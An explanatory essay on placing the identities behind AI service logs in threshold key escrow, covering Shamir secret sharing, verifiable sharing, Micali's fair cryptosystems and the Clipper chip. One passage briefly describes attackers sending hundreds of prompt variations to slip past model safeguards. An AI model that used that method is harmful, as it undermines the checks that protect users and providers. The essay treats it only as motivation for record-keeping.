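# Splitting the key that names misusers of AI services: threshold secret sharing and the lesson of the Clipper chip

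## What it means to put the identity behind an AI log in escrow

In key escrow, people other than the owner of encrypted data hold the key to it, or parts of that key, and may release what they hold only under conditions fixed in advance. Since 1993, when the US government announced an encryption chip called Clipper, the argument over escrow has mostly concerned private calls and messages. Escrow could also apply to the records that AI companies keep of their users. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic store much of what people type and what the models output, and some of those records show people trying to do harm. Putting the identity behind such a record in escrow means keeping the record but encrypting the user's name, so that nobody can recover the name until several independent bodies agree.

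Suppose a provider's software flags a record of a user working out, over several evenings, how to break into a hospital's network. The text is readable, but the user's name is encrypted, and five outside bodies (say a court, a privacy regulator, a university, a civil liberties group and an auditor) each hold part of the key. Recovering the name requires the parts held by any three of them. This is an illustration rather than a design, and it leaves open many questions, including who would appoint the five bodies and what evidence they would see.

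### What the log holds and where the name sits

An AI service log is the provider's stored record of prompts (the user's requests), answers and account data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a fair idea of the contents. It covers ChatGPT but not the content that business customers send through the company's programming interface. OpenAI collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also collects prompts and any uploaded files, images or recordings. The user's browser or device sends its Internet Protocol (IP) address, which is its address on the network, the time of each request and device identifiers.

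Several pieces of data can link a log to a person. The account may include the person's name. A bank knows who holds a payment card, and an internet provider often knows which subscriber has an IP address. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists an IP address as a single item that can identify someone, like a name or a social security number, in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Even without such an item, a website can recognise a visitor by an unusual combination of browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone.

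Escrow protects the user only if the provider has no access to another readable copy of the link between the user and the log. In the hospital example, encrypting the name field achieves little if the same record still shows the IP address. A provider that charges its customers also has to know who they are, and encryption achieves just as little if the billing department has its own table of who owns which account.

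### Pseudonymised records and anonymous ones

When the provider replaces the name with a code but a separate link from code to person still exists, the record is pseudonymised. In *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), the EDPB describes that link as extra information, "like a lookup table or a secret key". Recovering the identity behind such a record is called unmasking. Under EU law, a pseudonymised record is personal data, even when another party keeps the extra information.

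Separating the record from the name is ordinary practice. In one of the EDPB's examples, an app gives medical advice, and a quality-control division checks that advice using only codes in place of names. If a patient needs a warning, the division passes the code and the message to another team, which can look up the patient. In a second example, a "trust centre" holds the means of matching codes to people for a long-term health study. In both cases a single team or centre can identify people, and key splitting would divide that power.

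An anonymous record is one that nobody could realistically connect to a person again. Under the EDPB's draft 2026 guidelines, released for public consultation in July, the chance of identification need not be zero but must be insignificant in practice. Splitting the means of identification among several parties does not by itself meet that standard. The EDPB says that a person can remain identifiable even when other parties control the decryption, if someone is reasonably likely to bring the pieces together. A legal route to the missing information counts as a likely means of doing so. Anonymity can differ from one party to the next, so the record might be anonymous to an outside researcher who has no way to obtain the pieces from the five bodies. But for the provider in the example, the flagged record would almost certainly stay personal data, since the five bodies exist to make unmasking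 possible.

The text of the prompts can also identify a user, because people write about their jobs, their towns and their code, and they write in their own way. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) simulated a provider that holds a user's earlier conversations under a known identity and receives the later ones without it. They turned each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and looked for the closest match among the earlier ones. With the test set to wrongly match no more than 10% of the users who had no earlier history, they correctly re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the people using coding agents and for up to about 10% of ordinary chat users. The coding figure is based on only about 30 known users and the chat figure on 500 to 1,500, so the chat figure is the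 better guide to a large service. Rewriting the prompts to remove personal style made almost no difference.

Locking the name field stops anyone from reading the name off the record, but a determined reader can sometimes work it out from the text, even without the earlier conversations. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent with web search the partly redacted transcripts of 33 scientists who had described their past research to an AI interviewer. According to the researchers' manual check, which they call uncertain, the agent named nine of them correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Running the agent cost between one and four dollars per profile. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) contains a closer parallel, a search through 1,916 masked ChatGPT sessions. An agent combined hints of place, employer,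 research topic and dates with public career histories, and correctly named one person. The logs came from at most twelve people, and one success shows that such identification is possible but not how often it would work.

### Keys, escrow and the three-of-five rule

Encryption turns readable text into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. A key is in practice a long number. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) describes one procedure that uses an encryption key to turn text into ciphertext, and another that uses a decryption key to restore the text. In a symmetric scheme the two keys are the same. In a public-key scheme they differ, so one party can encrypt what only another can decrypt. The hospital example needs a public-key scheme, because a provider that encrypted the name with a symmetric key could decrypt it at any time.

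The encryption that protects a chat in transit does not help here because, as Axios points out, the provider is usually one end of the conversation and has the text unencrypted. The lock in the example instead covers a single field within the provider's own records. Engineers have built something similar for other purposes. In *Proteus* (2026), a framework for logs on phones and similar devices, the device encrypts the identifying fields and leaves the structure of the log intact for investigators. The device grants access for a range of days, and the investigators' server cannot derive keys for any earlier day. Even after decryption, the field contains a code for matching entries to one another rather than a plain name.

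Escrow adds the question of who keeps the decryption key. *A Taxonomy for Key Recovery Encryption Systems* (Denning and Branstad, 1997) defines the broader category, key recovery encryption, as encryption with a backup means of decryption for authorised persons "under certain prescribed conditions". Those persons may be users who have lost a key, company officers or government officials. "Key holder" covers all the parties that hold the backup, who have various names in the literature, such as "recovery agents" and, in Clipper's documents, "escrow agents".

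If one party holds the whole key, anyone who bribes it, hacks it or serves it with an order can expose every name in the log. If that party loses the key, no name can be recovered. The obvious remedy is to divide the key into parts, called shares. Clipper's designers split each chip's key between two government agencies and required both shares. Others among the thirty products and proposals that Denning and Branstad compare are more flexible. One commercial file-encryption program let a company split its master key among up to eight trustees, under a rule that let fewer than all of them recover it.

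The example uses a threshold rule, for which Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. Any three of the five bodies can recover the name, and fewer than three learn nothing about it. Even two holders who pool their shares are no closer to the key than a stranger is. Tearing a written password into five strips would be less secure, because each strip would reveal some of the letters and make the rest easier to guess. If two of the five bodies refuse, close down or lose their shares, the other three can still act. However, a user has to trust that none of the ten possible groups of three will ever combine improperly. Requiring all five would prevent three bodies from acting alone, but it would also give each body a veto.

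If the three holders hand over their shares to be combined, whoever assembles the key can keep it and, if one key locks every name field, open them all. Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder uses its share to compute a partial result, the partial results combine into the name, and the whole key never exists in one place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* that the sharing "remains in place even during the computation". The idea was in print by 1993, but official standards have come slowly. NIST published its first call for such schemes in January 2026, to gather public reference material.

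### Detecting, reading and naming

The phrase "access to the logs" conflates three decisions, each of which can be made without the others. In detecting, a person or program decides that a pattern of use looks like misuse. In reading, a person decides to look at the text. In naming, someone decides to find out who the user was.

Two policies from the summer of 2026 separate detecting misuse from reading conversations. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) that it keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days so that software can search them for patterns. No employee can read them by default. Human review is a separate step, open to a small set of approved reviewers, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI went further. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026),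 it previewed a system for business customers in which software examines related conversations and passes on only the type and severity of a problem. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff do not see it even after a flag.

Neither arrangement restricts access to the name. OpenAI can decide on enforcement after a signal, so it has to know which customer the signal concerns. In the hospital example, the provider can read the text but not the name. Splitting a key controls only the step that requires that key. Five people who share the key to the name field can't control what the software flags or which employee reads the conversation, and if the text itself identifies the user, its readers don't need the key holders.

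The steps also depend on one another in a way that cryptography cannot resolve. Before three bodies agree to name someone, they will want to know why. If the provider shows them the conversation, up to five more organisations read it. If it shows them a summary, they rely on the judgement of the company that raised the flag.

### Why keep such records, and why fear them

The argument for keeping records is that some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic cites attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards, and espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests. OpenAI's staff see the same problem. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example from Axios in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's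 software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest system administrator could ask either question. The companies disagree about where the records should be stored and who should control them, but both accept that software has to compare conversations over time.

The case against is that a lasting record endangers everyone in it, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of intimate chats that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that". In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, as Axios reported; the order has since ended. Beyond the courts, the EDPB lists rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals among those who might try to identify people in a data set, and it warns that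 the odds of success usually rise as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available.

Escrow is appealing because detecting misuse across many sessions seems to require only a stable code, not a name. If both suspicious conversations carry the same code, the software can link them without knowing whose they are. But a stable code also groups one person's writing together, and an accumulation of small cues identified the user in the ChatGPT logs. Nor does a code for each account reveal a group working through several accounts, a danger that OpenAI mentions. To link those accounts, a provider might want the payment and network details that escrow is supposed to lock away.

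Still, a threshold has one clear advantage over a single custodian, which is that it resists abuse better. Even *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which favours escrow by the state, rates the threshold model higher on this. How much the advantage matters depends on whether several parties can in fact jointly unmask a user whom none of them could name alone, and on where escrow has failed in practice.

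## 1979–1992: dividing a secret so that several people must combine their parts

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) introduced the threshold rule with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to keep their documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. This is because each group of five needs its own lock, to which only the other six hold keys, and there are 462 ways to pick five people from eleven. The five bodies in the hospital example, with their rule of three, would need only ten locks and six keys each, but the count grows exponentially with the size of the group. Shamir replaced the padlocks with arithmetic, so each person keeps a single number no longer than the secret.

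### Shares as points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, t points determine a curve of degree t − 1 or less, meaning one whose formula contains no power of x above t − 1. Shamir makes the secret the height of the curve at x = 0. The person who divides the secret, whom cryptographers call the dealer, picks the rest of the curve at random and gives each key holder the height at some other point. For a secret s and a threshold t, the dealer forms

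f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

with random coefficients a₁ to aₜ₋₁, and holder number i receives the share f(i).

The dealer also picks a prime number p, larger than both the secret and the number of holders, and everyone keeps only the remainder of each result after division by p. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field, in which adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing (except by zero) always give another number in the same range. With p = 17, for example, dividing by 8 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.

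If the secret is 11, the threshold is three of five holders, and p = 17, the dealer might draw the coefficients 8 and 7, which gives f(x) = 11 + 8x + 7x².

| Key holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | 26 | 55 | 98 | 155 | 226 |
| Share (remainder modulo 17) | 9 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Using remainders helps keep the secret hidden. In ordinary arithmetic with positive coefficients, holder 1 would have the number 26 and would know that the secret was less than 26, whereas the remainder 9 doesn't rule out any possible secret.

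Any three holders recover the secret by Lagrange interpolation, a standard formula for the curve through a given set of points. They need only the curve's value at x = 0, which is a weighted sum of their shares. To find the weight of holder i, multiply together j/(j − i) for each other holder j in the group. For holders 1, 3 and 5:

- holder 1 has the weight 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8, which is 4 modulo 17;
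- holder 3 has the weight 1/(−2) × 5/2 = −5/4, which is 3;
- holder 5 has the weight 1/(−4) × 3/(−2) = 3/8, which is 11.

The sum is 4 × 9 + 3 × 13 + 11 × 5 = 130. Dividing 130 by 17 leaves a remainder of 11, which is the secret. The weights depend only on who takes part, so they can be public.

If holder 5 stays away, the shares of holders 1 and 3 contribute 36 + 39 = 75, which is 7 modulo 17, so the secret must be 7 + 11y modulo 17, where y is the missing share. As y runs from 0 to 16, this gives 7, 1, 12, 6, 0, 11, 5, 16, 10, 4, 15, 9, 3, 14, 8, 2 and 13, so every possible secret appears exactly once. Each secret corresponds to a single curve through the two known points (9x², for instance, fits both shares and has the secret 0), and because the dealer drew the coefficients at random, all 17 curves were equally likely. The draw must allow 0 as the coefficient of x². Otherwise holders 1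 and 3 could rule out the secret 7, because the curve through their points with that secret is the straight line 7 + 2x.

More computing power would not help the two holders, because their shares contain no information about the secret. In a field this small, anyone has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the secret, so a real key needs a much larger prime. Alternatively, the dealer can cut the key into blocks and share each block separately. Shamir calculated that blocks of about sixteen bits would be enough for up to 64,000 shares.

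This guarantee covers only the shares. In a public-key scheme like the one in the hospital example, anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one, so the user's name is still only as safe as the encryption.

### Who can act, who can block, and who has how many shares

Shamir had in mind "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes a court, a regulator and a civil liberties group fairly well. The choice of t and n determines how many of them can act and how many can block the others. Under a three-of-five rule, any three can act and any three can block, while under a four-of-five rule, any two can block. Shamir recommended setting n at 2t − 1, as in the three-of-five rule. If a fire then destroyed two shares and a thief copied two of the remaining three, the rightful holders could still recover the key but the thief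 could not.

Some people can hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company cheque takes three shares. The president has three, each vice-president has two and each executive has one, so the president can sign alone. Likewise, if unmasking a user takes three shares, the number of bodies that must agree depends on how many shares each one holds.

A dealer can replace the shares without changing the secret by drawing a new curve with the same value at x = 0. If the new curve is 11 + 3x + 5x², the five shares become 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. A thief who copied shares 1 and 3 before the change and share 5 after it would get 2 instead of 11 from combining them. Replacing the shares protects the key only if the holders destroy their old ones, since any three old shares still give the right answer. The same problem arises when a holder leaves. Shamir counts a share as deleted only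 when the departing holder has made it inaccessible "even to himself", and nobody else can check that.

Shamir first issued the paper as a technical memo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 1979. In June George Blakley presented a different threshold scheme at a computing conference in New York. In Blakley's scheme each share is a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the secret is the point where enough of the planes meet. Shamir described Blakley's scheme as somewhat less efficient than his own, and most later work on escrow has used Shamir's polynomial method.

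### Splitting by exclusive-or

If all the holders must take part, the dealer can use a simpler method based on exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits position by position and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The secret 11 is 1011 in binary. The dealer draws a random string, such as 0110, and gives it to one holder. The other holder gets 1101, which is the exclusive-or of the secret and the random string. Applying exclusive-or to the two parts gives 1011 again. For five holders, the dealer draws four random strings and calculates a fifth so that combining all five with exclusive-or gives the secret. Clipper's designers used a two-part split of this kind for each chip's key.

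The French cryptographer David Pointcheval notes in lecture slides that, in this scheme, all but one of the holders can pool their parts and still have no information about the secret. But if a single holder refuses or is unable to cooperate, the secret is "lost forever".

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) suffered such a loss in 2025, when it elected its officers with Helios, an online voting system. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result. Helios does not depend on exclusive-or, but the association had set it up to require all three parts, and one trustee lost his, so nobody could decrypt the tally. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, by Schneier, quotes the association's statement that the rule was meant to stop two trustees from colluding to learn how people had voted. A second vote ran from 21 November to 20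 December, according to the IACR (2025), and NDTV reported that two of the three keys would be enough from then on. Two trustees can therefore now collude in that way. An escrow of names involves the same choice between protecting against collusion and protecting against lost keys. If it requires every share, losing one could make every name in the log unrecoverable.

### A dealer or a holder who cheats

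Shamir's method works if everyone follows the instructions. A dishonest holder can announce a false share at recovery, and the others will compute a wrong secret without noticing. The dealer can prevent this fairly easily by signing each share when handing it out. A dishonest dealer is a harder problem. Suppose that in the example above the dealer gives holder 5 a share of 6 instead of 5. Holders 1, 2 and 3 still recover 11, but holders 1, 3 and 5 recover 5, and neither group can tell from its own shares that anything is wrong.

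Verifiable secret sharing lets holders check their shares when they receive them. Benny Chor, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Baruch Awerbuch published the first such scheme in 1985, but it required messages back and forth. Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987) removed this exchange, so a dealer could in principle share a secret among a whole nation. In Feldman's scheme, the dealer publishes the coefficients of the curve in a disguised form, and each holder tests a share against them.

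The earlier numbers can illustrate the check if we leave out some refinements that Feldman added to prove the scheme secure. The example uses powers of 8, keeping only their remainders after division by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents obey the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the shares. The dealer publishes 8¹¹ = 23, 8⁸ = 61 and 8⁷ = 72, one number for each coefficient. Holder 3, whose share is 13, computes 8¹³ = 30 and compares it with 23 × 61³ × 72⁹, which is also 30. The two agree because multiplying powers adds their exponents, and the dealer should have calculated the share as 11 + 8 × 3 + 7 × 9, modulo 17. A false share of 12 would have given 81 instead of 30.

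With numbers this small, anyone can list the powers of 8 and read off the secret. Finding the exponent from the power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no one has published a fast way to solve it on ordinary computers when the numbers are large and well chosen. Feldman thought that about 1,000 bits would be a reasonable size.

Anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could then compute the secret from the published value 23. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) removes this weakness. The dealer mixes a second random number into each published value, so that these values reveal nothing about the secret even to someone with unlimited computing power. However, a dealer who could solve that problem could now hand out inconsistent shares, and each share is twice as long as the secret.

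Pedersen showed that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can both prevent an all-powerful dealer from producing inconsistent shares and hide the secret from someone with unlimited computing power. Under the first guarantee, once two of the holders in a three-of-five scheme have valid shares, any third share that passes the check must lead to the same secret. The two holders could therefore try numbers until one passed, and recover the secret without a third person. The search might take an impossibly long time, but someone with unlimited computing power could finish it. This matters less for an escrowed decryption key, because in the kind of encryption that uses such powers, the public key is itself a value like 23, and anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could attack that instead.

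Neither check protects against a dealer who distributes valid shares but keeps a copy of the secret. If an AI provider generated the key and dealt the shares, the five bodies could confirm that their shares were good, but they would have to take the provider's word that it had deleted the original. Pedersen also described a way to do without a dealer. Each holder picks a random number and shares it verifiably with all the others, then adds up the shares it receives. These totals are shares of a new secret, the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody has seen. If at least one participant chose honestly and fewer than the threshold collude, the sum is random and remains hidden. Participants sign the shares they send, so anyone who receives a bad one can publish it as evidence. In Pedersen's version, however, the person who publishes it then stops, and the group would presumably have to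 start again.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

The cheque-signing machine in Shamir's paper reads three executives' cards, puts together a temporary copy of the signature key and signs the cheque. It then destroys the copy, and everyone has to trust it to do so.

Threshold decryption removes the need for such a machine. Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel published a practical method for it in 1989. The university lecture notes *Distributed Protocols* call each holder's contribution a partial decryption and explain that a group can use the same shared key many times without loss of security.

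With the same numbers as before, and all arithmetic modulo 103, the private key is 11, which nobody holds, and the public key is 8¹¹ = 23. Let the number 5 stand for a user's name. To lock it, the provider picks a random exponent, say 2, and computes 8² = 64 and 23² = 14. It then multiplies the name by 14, which acts as a mask, to get 70. It stores 64 and 70 and discards the exponent.

To unlock the name, holders 1, 3 and 5 each raise 64 to the power of their own share and hand over the results, which are 64⁹ = 8, 64¹³ = 76 and 64⁵ = 93. Whoever combines them uses the weights from before as exponents and finds that 8⁴ × 76³ × 93¹¹ = 14. Dividing 70 by 14 gives the name, 5. Nobody calculates the private key at any point. Another record would have a different random exponent, so these three results would not open it, and anyone who wanted to open it would have to ask the holders again.

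Threshold decryption gives the holders control over each record, which they would not have if they surrendered their shares. But they cannot tell from the ciphertext whose name they are unlocking, or whether the record is the one described to them. Threshold decryption also does not check what the provider put in the field. If the provider encrypted the wrong name or a blank, the holders would recover exactly that, even though the decryption worked correctly. And if three holders secretly agree to open a record, the decryption leaves no mathematical trace, a weakness that cryptographers began to address much later.

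### Fair cryptosystems

In *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*, written for a 1992 conference, Micali (1993) applied verifiable sharing to lawful wiretaps. Micali complained of a "one-bit debate" in which citizens had either unlimited privacy or none, and wanted a system that would protect law-abiding people and be useless to criminals. Ordinary secret sharing was not enough, because a criminal has no reason to give judges working shares of a key when the shares serve only to let the police listen.

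Under Micali's scheme, every user chooses a private key and its public counterpart, splits the private key into parts, and gives one part in confidence to each of several trustees. The trustees might be federal judges, or a mix that includes Congress and a civil rights group. Each trustee checks the part and, if it is valid, signs an approval. A central office lists the user's public key in a directory only after all the trustees have approved. If a court orders it, the trustees give their parts to the government, which combines them to recover that user's private key.

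The trustees need to verify both that their parts fit together and that the parts add up to the private key for this particular public key. Many of the existing verifiable schemes could not show the second. Micali solved this for two popular kinds of encryption. The simpler solution uses powers of a fixed number, as in the examples above. The user picks five random numbers and uses their sum as the private key. The user then raises the fixed number to each of the five to get five public values, whose product is the public key. Each trustee checks that one secret number matches one public value, and the central office checks that the five values multiply to the public key.

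This version needs all five trustees. For a three-of-five rule, Micali had the user split the key separately for each of the ten possible groups of three, so every trustee keeps six numbers. This is practical only when there are few trustees. An alternative keeps the five-part split but gives each part to three different people, which takes fifteen trustees. A thief then has to corrupt one holder of each part.

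Because every user has a separate key, assembling one exposes only that user's messages. But it exposes all of them, and Micali saw that the police might keep listening after the court's permission expired. One remedy was a new key every month. A more efficient one derives a key for each date from a tree of numbers, so that the trustees can release a few values that cover the permitted days and no others. The Proteus framework for device logs similarly limits access to a range of days.

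Micali also worried that a trustee might warn the suspect, and devised a way to keep trustees from knowing whose key they were helping to recover. The central office stores each part in encrypted form. A judge multiplies the encrypted part by a disguising factor, the trustee decrypts the product, and the judge removes the disguise. This prevents tip-offs but weakens the trustee as a check. If a civil liberties group serving as trustee cannot see whose key it is releasing, it cannot object that the target is a journalist or notice that the same person has come up ten times. Any escrow of names faces this conflict, because key holders need to know about a case to judge it, and the same knowledge could let them warn the suspect.

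Micali called the chance of an adversary corrupting five out of five federal judges "absolutely remote". The proof of security assumes this estimate about institutions is correct. He conceded that trustees might routinely conspire under a dictatorship, but replied that a dictator would ban encryption anyway. He left the choice and number of trustees to public debate.

### A second key inside an approved one

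Criminals could avoid the whole system by using some other kind of encryption. Micali's answer was mainly that this would be inconvenient. Criminals outside the system would lack the trustworthy public directory of keys that lets anyone exchange secret messages with a stranger. They would also struggle to buy mass-produced secure telephones that used their own keys. The government would at least not be building a secure network for them.

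Kilian and Leighton (1994), in *Failsafe Key Escrow*, argued that users could evade Micali's system because they choose their own keys. A user can choose a public key from which anyone who knows a published rule can derive a second public key, and only the user has the private key that matches the second. Correspondents look up the approved key in the official directory, apply the rule, and use the second key to encrypt messages that the trustees cannot decrypt with their parts. The approved key is genuine and works normally, so it passes every check, and the authorities cannot tell which entries conceal another key. The idea came from work in the 1980s by Gustavus Simmons and by Desmedt on hiding messages inside cryptographic data.

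Verifiable sharing itself still works despite this objection, because the trustees' parts do combine into the approved private key. The flaw is the assumption that the user will use only that key. An AI company's customer would not choose a key in an escrowed log, so this trick has no direct equivalent there. The provider, or whoever else generates the key and fills in the name, is the party whose choices need checking.

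Letting the government choose the keys would stop the abuse, but users could not then be sure that their keys were secure. Having the government offer a hundred keys to choose from would not settle the matter either, because it might offer a hundred weak ones, and a user could still hide a few bits of information in the choice. Kilian and Leighton therefore had the two sides choose each key together:

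1. The authorities pick a random number B and commit to it, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope.
2. The user picks a secret number A and announces its disguised form, the fixed number raised to the power A.
3. The user shares A verifiably among the trustees.
4. The authorities reveal B to the user. Anyone who knows B can combine it with the disguised A to obtain the public key, and the authorities publish that key.
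5. The user's private key is A + B.

The authorities fix B before they learn anything about A, so they cannot force a weak key. The user fixes A without knowing B, so the user cannot choose a key that hides a second key. Even if the user picks a birthday for A, the private key is still random. The trustees hold shares of A and the authorities keep B, so together they can still compute the sum under a court order.

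Kilian and Leighton only sketched the proof that this closes the loophole. They acknowledged that other fields in the directory need restrictions too, since a user could register under a name that contained a long string of digits and hide a key there. They also acknowledged that the method can't stop two people who already share a secret from using it to encrypt their messages, and can only ensure that the escrow system doesn't help them.

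Both sides of the argument had patent interests. A patent filing covered Leighton's method, and Micali had received a patent in January 1994 for *Fair cryptosystems and methods of use*. Kilian and Leighton reported that the US government had acquired a licence to Micali's technology by August of that year.

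## 1993–1994: how the Clipper chip and its two escrow agents worked

By the time Micali received his patent in January 1994, the US government had been programming chips for its own escrow system for four months. It had announced the plan on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), a presidential directive with a press statement and questions and answers, introduced a chip called Clipper. Clipper would encrypt telephone calls more strongly than the existing government standard, but police with legal authority could still decrypt them. The directive required the Attorney General to ask manufacturers to build the chip into their products and to find organizations to hold the keys.

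"Exceptional access" is now the term for a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes escrowed encryption as one approach to it, which lets authorities read a message without breaking the cipher.

In February 1994 the Secretary of Commerce approved NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (FIPS 185), which covered sensitive but unclassified calls, faxes and computer data sent over telephone lines. Use was voluntary for federal agencies and private companies, and NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in 2015. *Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 magazine article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest account of how the system ran. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the classified design at the government's invitation, and Smid managed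 the escrow programme at NIST. Their article describes the system's safeguards but does not assess how well they would work.

### A secret cipher in a sealed chip

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack. It is a symmetric cipher that encrypts data in 64-bit blocks over 32 rounds, using an 80-bit key. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, compared it with the existing Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. Skipjack's 24 extra key bits give it about 17 million times as many possible keys.

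The NSA kept Skipjack classified so that nobody could build a product with the same strong cipher but no escrow. To reassure the public, the government let several outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine the algorithm. They reported in July 1993 that they saw no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor or of anyone breaking the cipher by a known method. Others could check this only after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir then found an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds. It was only slightly faster than trying every key, so the reviewers seem to have been right about the cipher.

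A secret cipher had to be in hardware, because anyone can take software apart. VLSI Technology manufactured the chips, and Mykotronx, a Californian company, programmed them. A programmed chip cost $26, according to the Crypto Museum. AT&T put it in the TSD-3600, a device that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), which answered public comments on the standard, estimated that the chip would resist attack for one to four years by a specialised laboratory with $1–4 million to spend.

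Each chip contained three values besides the cipher:

- an 80-bit unit key, different for every chip;
- a 32-bit identifier, which worked as a serial number;
- an 80-bit family key, the same in all the chips.

When the user pressed a button to start a secure call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which encrypted the call in both directions. The chip used its unit key only to encrypt a copy of the session key for the police. Nobody could change the unit key after the chip was programmed.

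### Making a unit key and dividing it

Mykotronx programmed the chips in a vault. Three days after the announcement, Denning published the first description of a programming session. A representative of each escrow agent would type a secret 80-bit number into a laptop, and these two numbers would be the seeds for every key made in the session. The laptop would pad each chip's serial number in three ways and encrypt each version under the seeds. The first 80 of the resulting 192 bits became one share of the chip's unit key, and the next 80 became the other. The unit key was the exclusive-or of the two shares. After about 300 chips, each representative would leave with one share of every key on floppy disks, and someone might destroy the laptop as an extra precaution.

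In this plan, the seeds and the serial numbers determined every unit key. Anyone who had both seeds and knew the cipher and the padding could therefore have recomputed every unit key in the batch. Two people complained to NIST that the method of generating unit keys was too predictable.

The method in use by the middle of 1994 added more randomness. Each escrow agent generated a random seed and a second value, the key number, on a computer that also measured the timing of keystrokes. Its officers carried these to the vault on disks in numbered packages that would show tampering. There, a workstation mixed the seeds with further typing and produced two random values for each chip, the unit key and the first share. It calculated the second share from them:

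share 2 = unit key ⊕ share 1

where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. The workstation then encrypted both shares under a key that it had made from the two agents' key numbers. As a result, neither agent could read even its own share without the other's key number.

According to Denning and Smid, an officer from each escrow agent had to be in the room throughout. If one stepped out, everyone left and the officers double-locked the door. At the end, the officers erased the key data, locked the hard disks in a safe and took away four copies of each encrypted share, two for a main store and two for a backup.

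The escrow system used a two-of-two split rather than a Shamir threshold, so either agent could block decryption by withholding its share. The four copies protected against fires and damaged disks, but no third agent could replace one that refused to cooperate.

NIST required each share to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". In the procedure that Denning and Smid describe, however, one workstation generated both shares and held the complete unit key, which it had to load into the chip. The two agents supplied some of the randomness and watched, but, as in any scheme with a dealer, they had to trust that the workstation kept no copy of the key. The chip could not enforce two-party control either. NIST acknowledged that such control had not been among the chip's original design criteria and that administrative controls would have to provide it.

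The government took ten months to name the agents. The White House had promised "two independent entities", and Denning had written that one or both might be outside the government. On 4 February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno chose NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) attributes the choice to their ability to protect sensitive information and to respond quickly when investigators encountered encryption during a wiretap. Both agents therefore belonged to departments under the same president, and NIST had also issued the standard and employed the programme's manager.

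### The Law Enforcement Access Field

At the start of an encrypted call, each chip sent the other a three-part, 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted under the sending chip's unit key | 80 bits | Gives police the key to the call once they have the unit key |
| Identifier of the sending chip | 32 bits | Shows police which shares to request |
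| Checksum, officially the "escrow authenticator" | 16 bits | Reveals damage or tampering |

The chip encrypted all three parts together under the family key. If K is the session key, U the unit key, N the identifier, C the checksum and F the family key, the field is

E(F; E(U; K) ‖ N ‖ C)

where E(F; …) means encryption under the key F and ‖ means that one part follows another. Two layers of encryption protected the session key, and only one protected the identifier.

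The designers had to stop people from using Skipjack while sending a false field, because police could not decrypt such a call. The receiving chip checked the field before it would decrypt anything. *System and method for key escrow encryption*, a later patent, explains the check. The receiving chip also has the family key, so it can remove the outer layer and test whether the checksum is correct for the session key that the two telephones have just agreed on. It doesn't have the sender's unit key, so it cannot decrypt the 80-bit part to see whether it contains the right session key. The check therefore relied on the checksum alone, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that sixteen bits were too few to keep false fields from passing.

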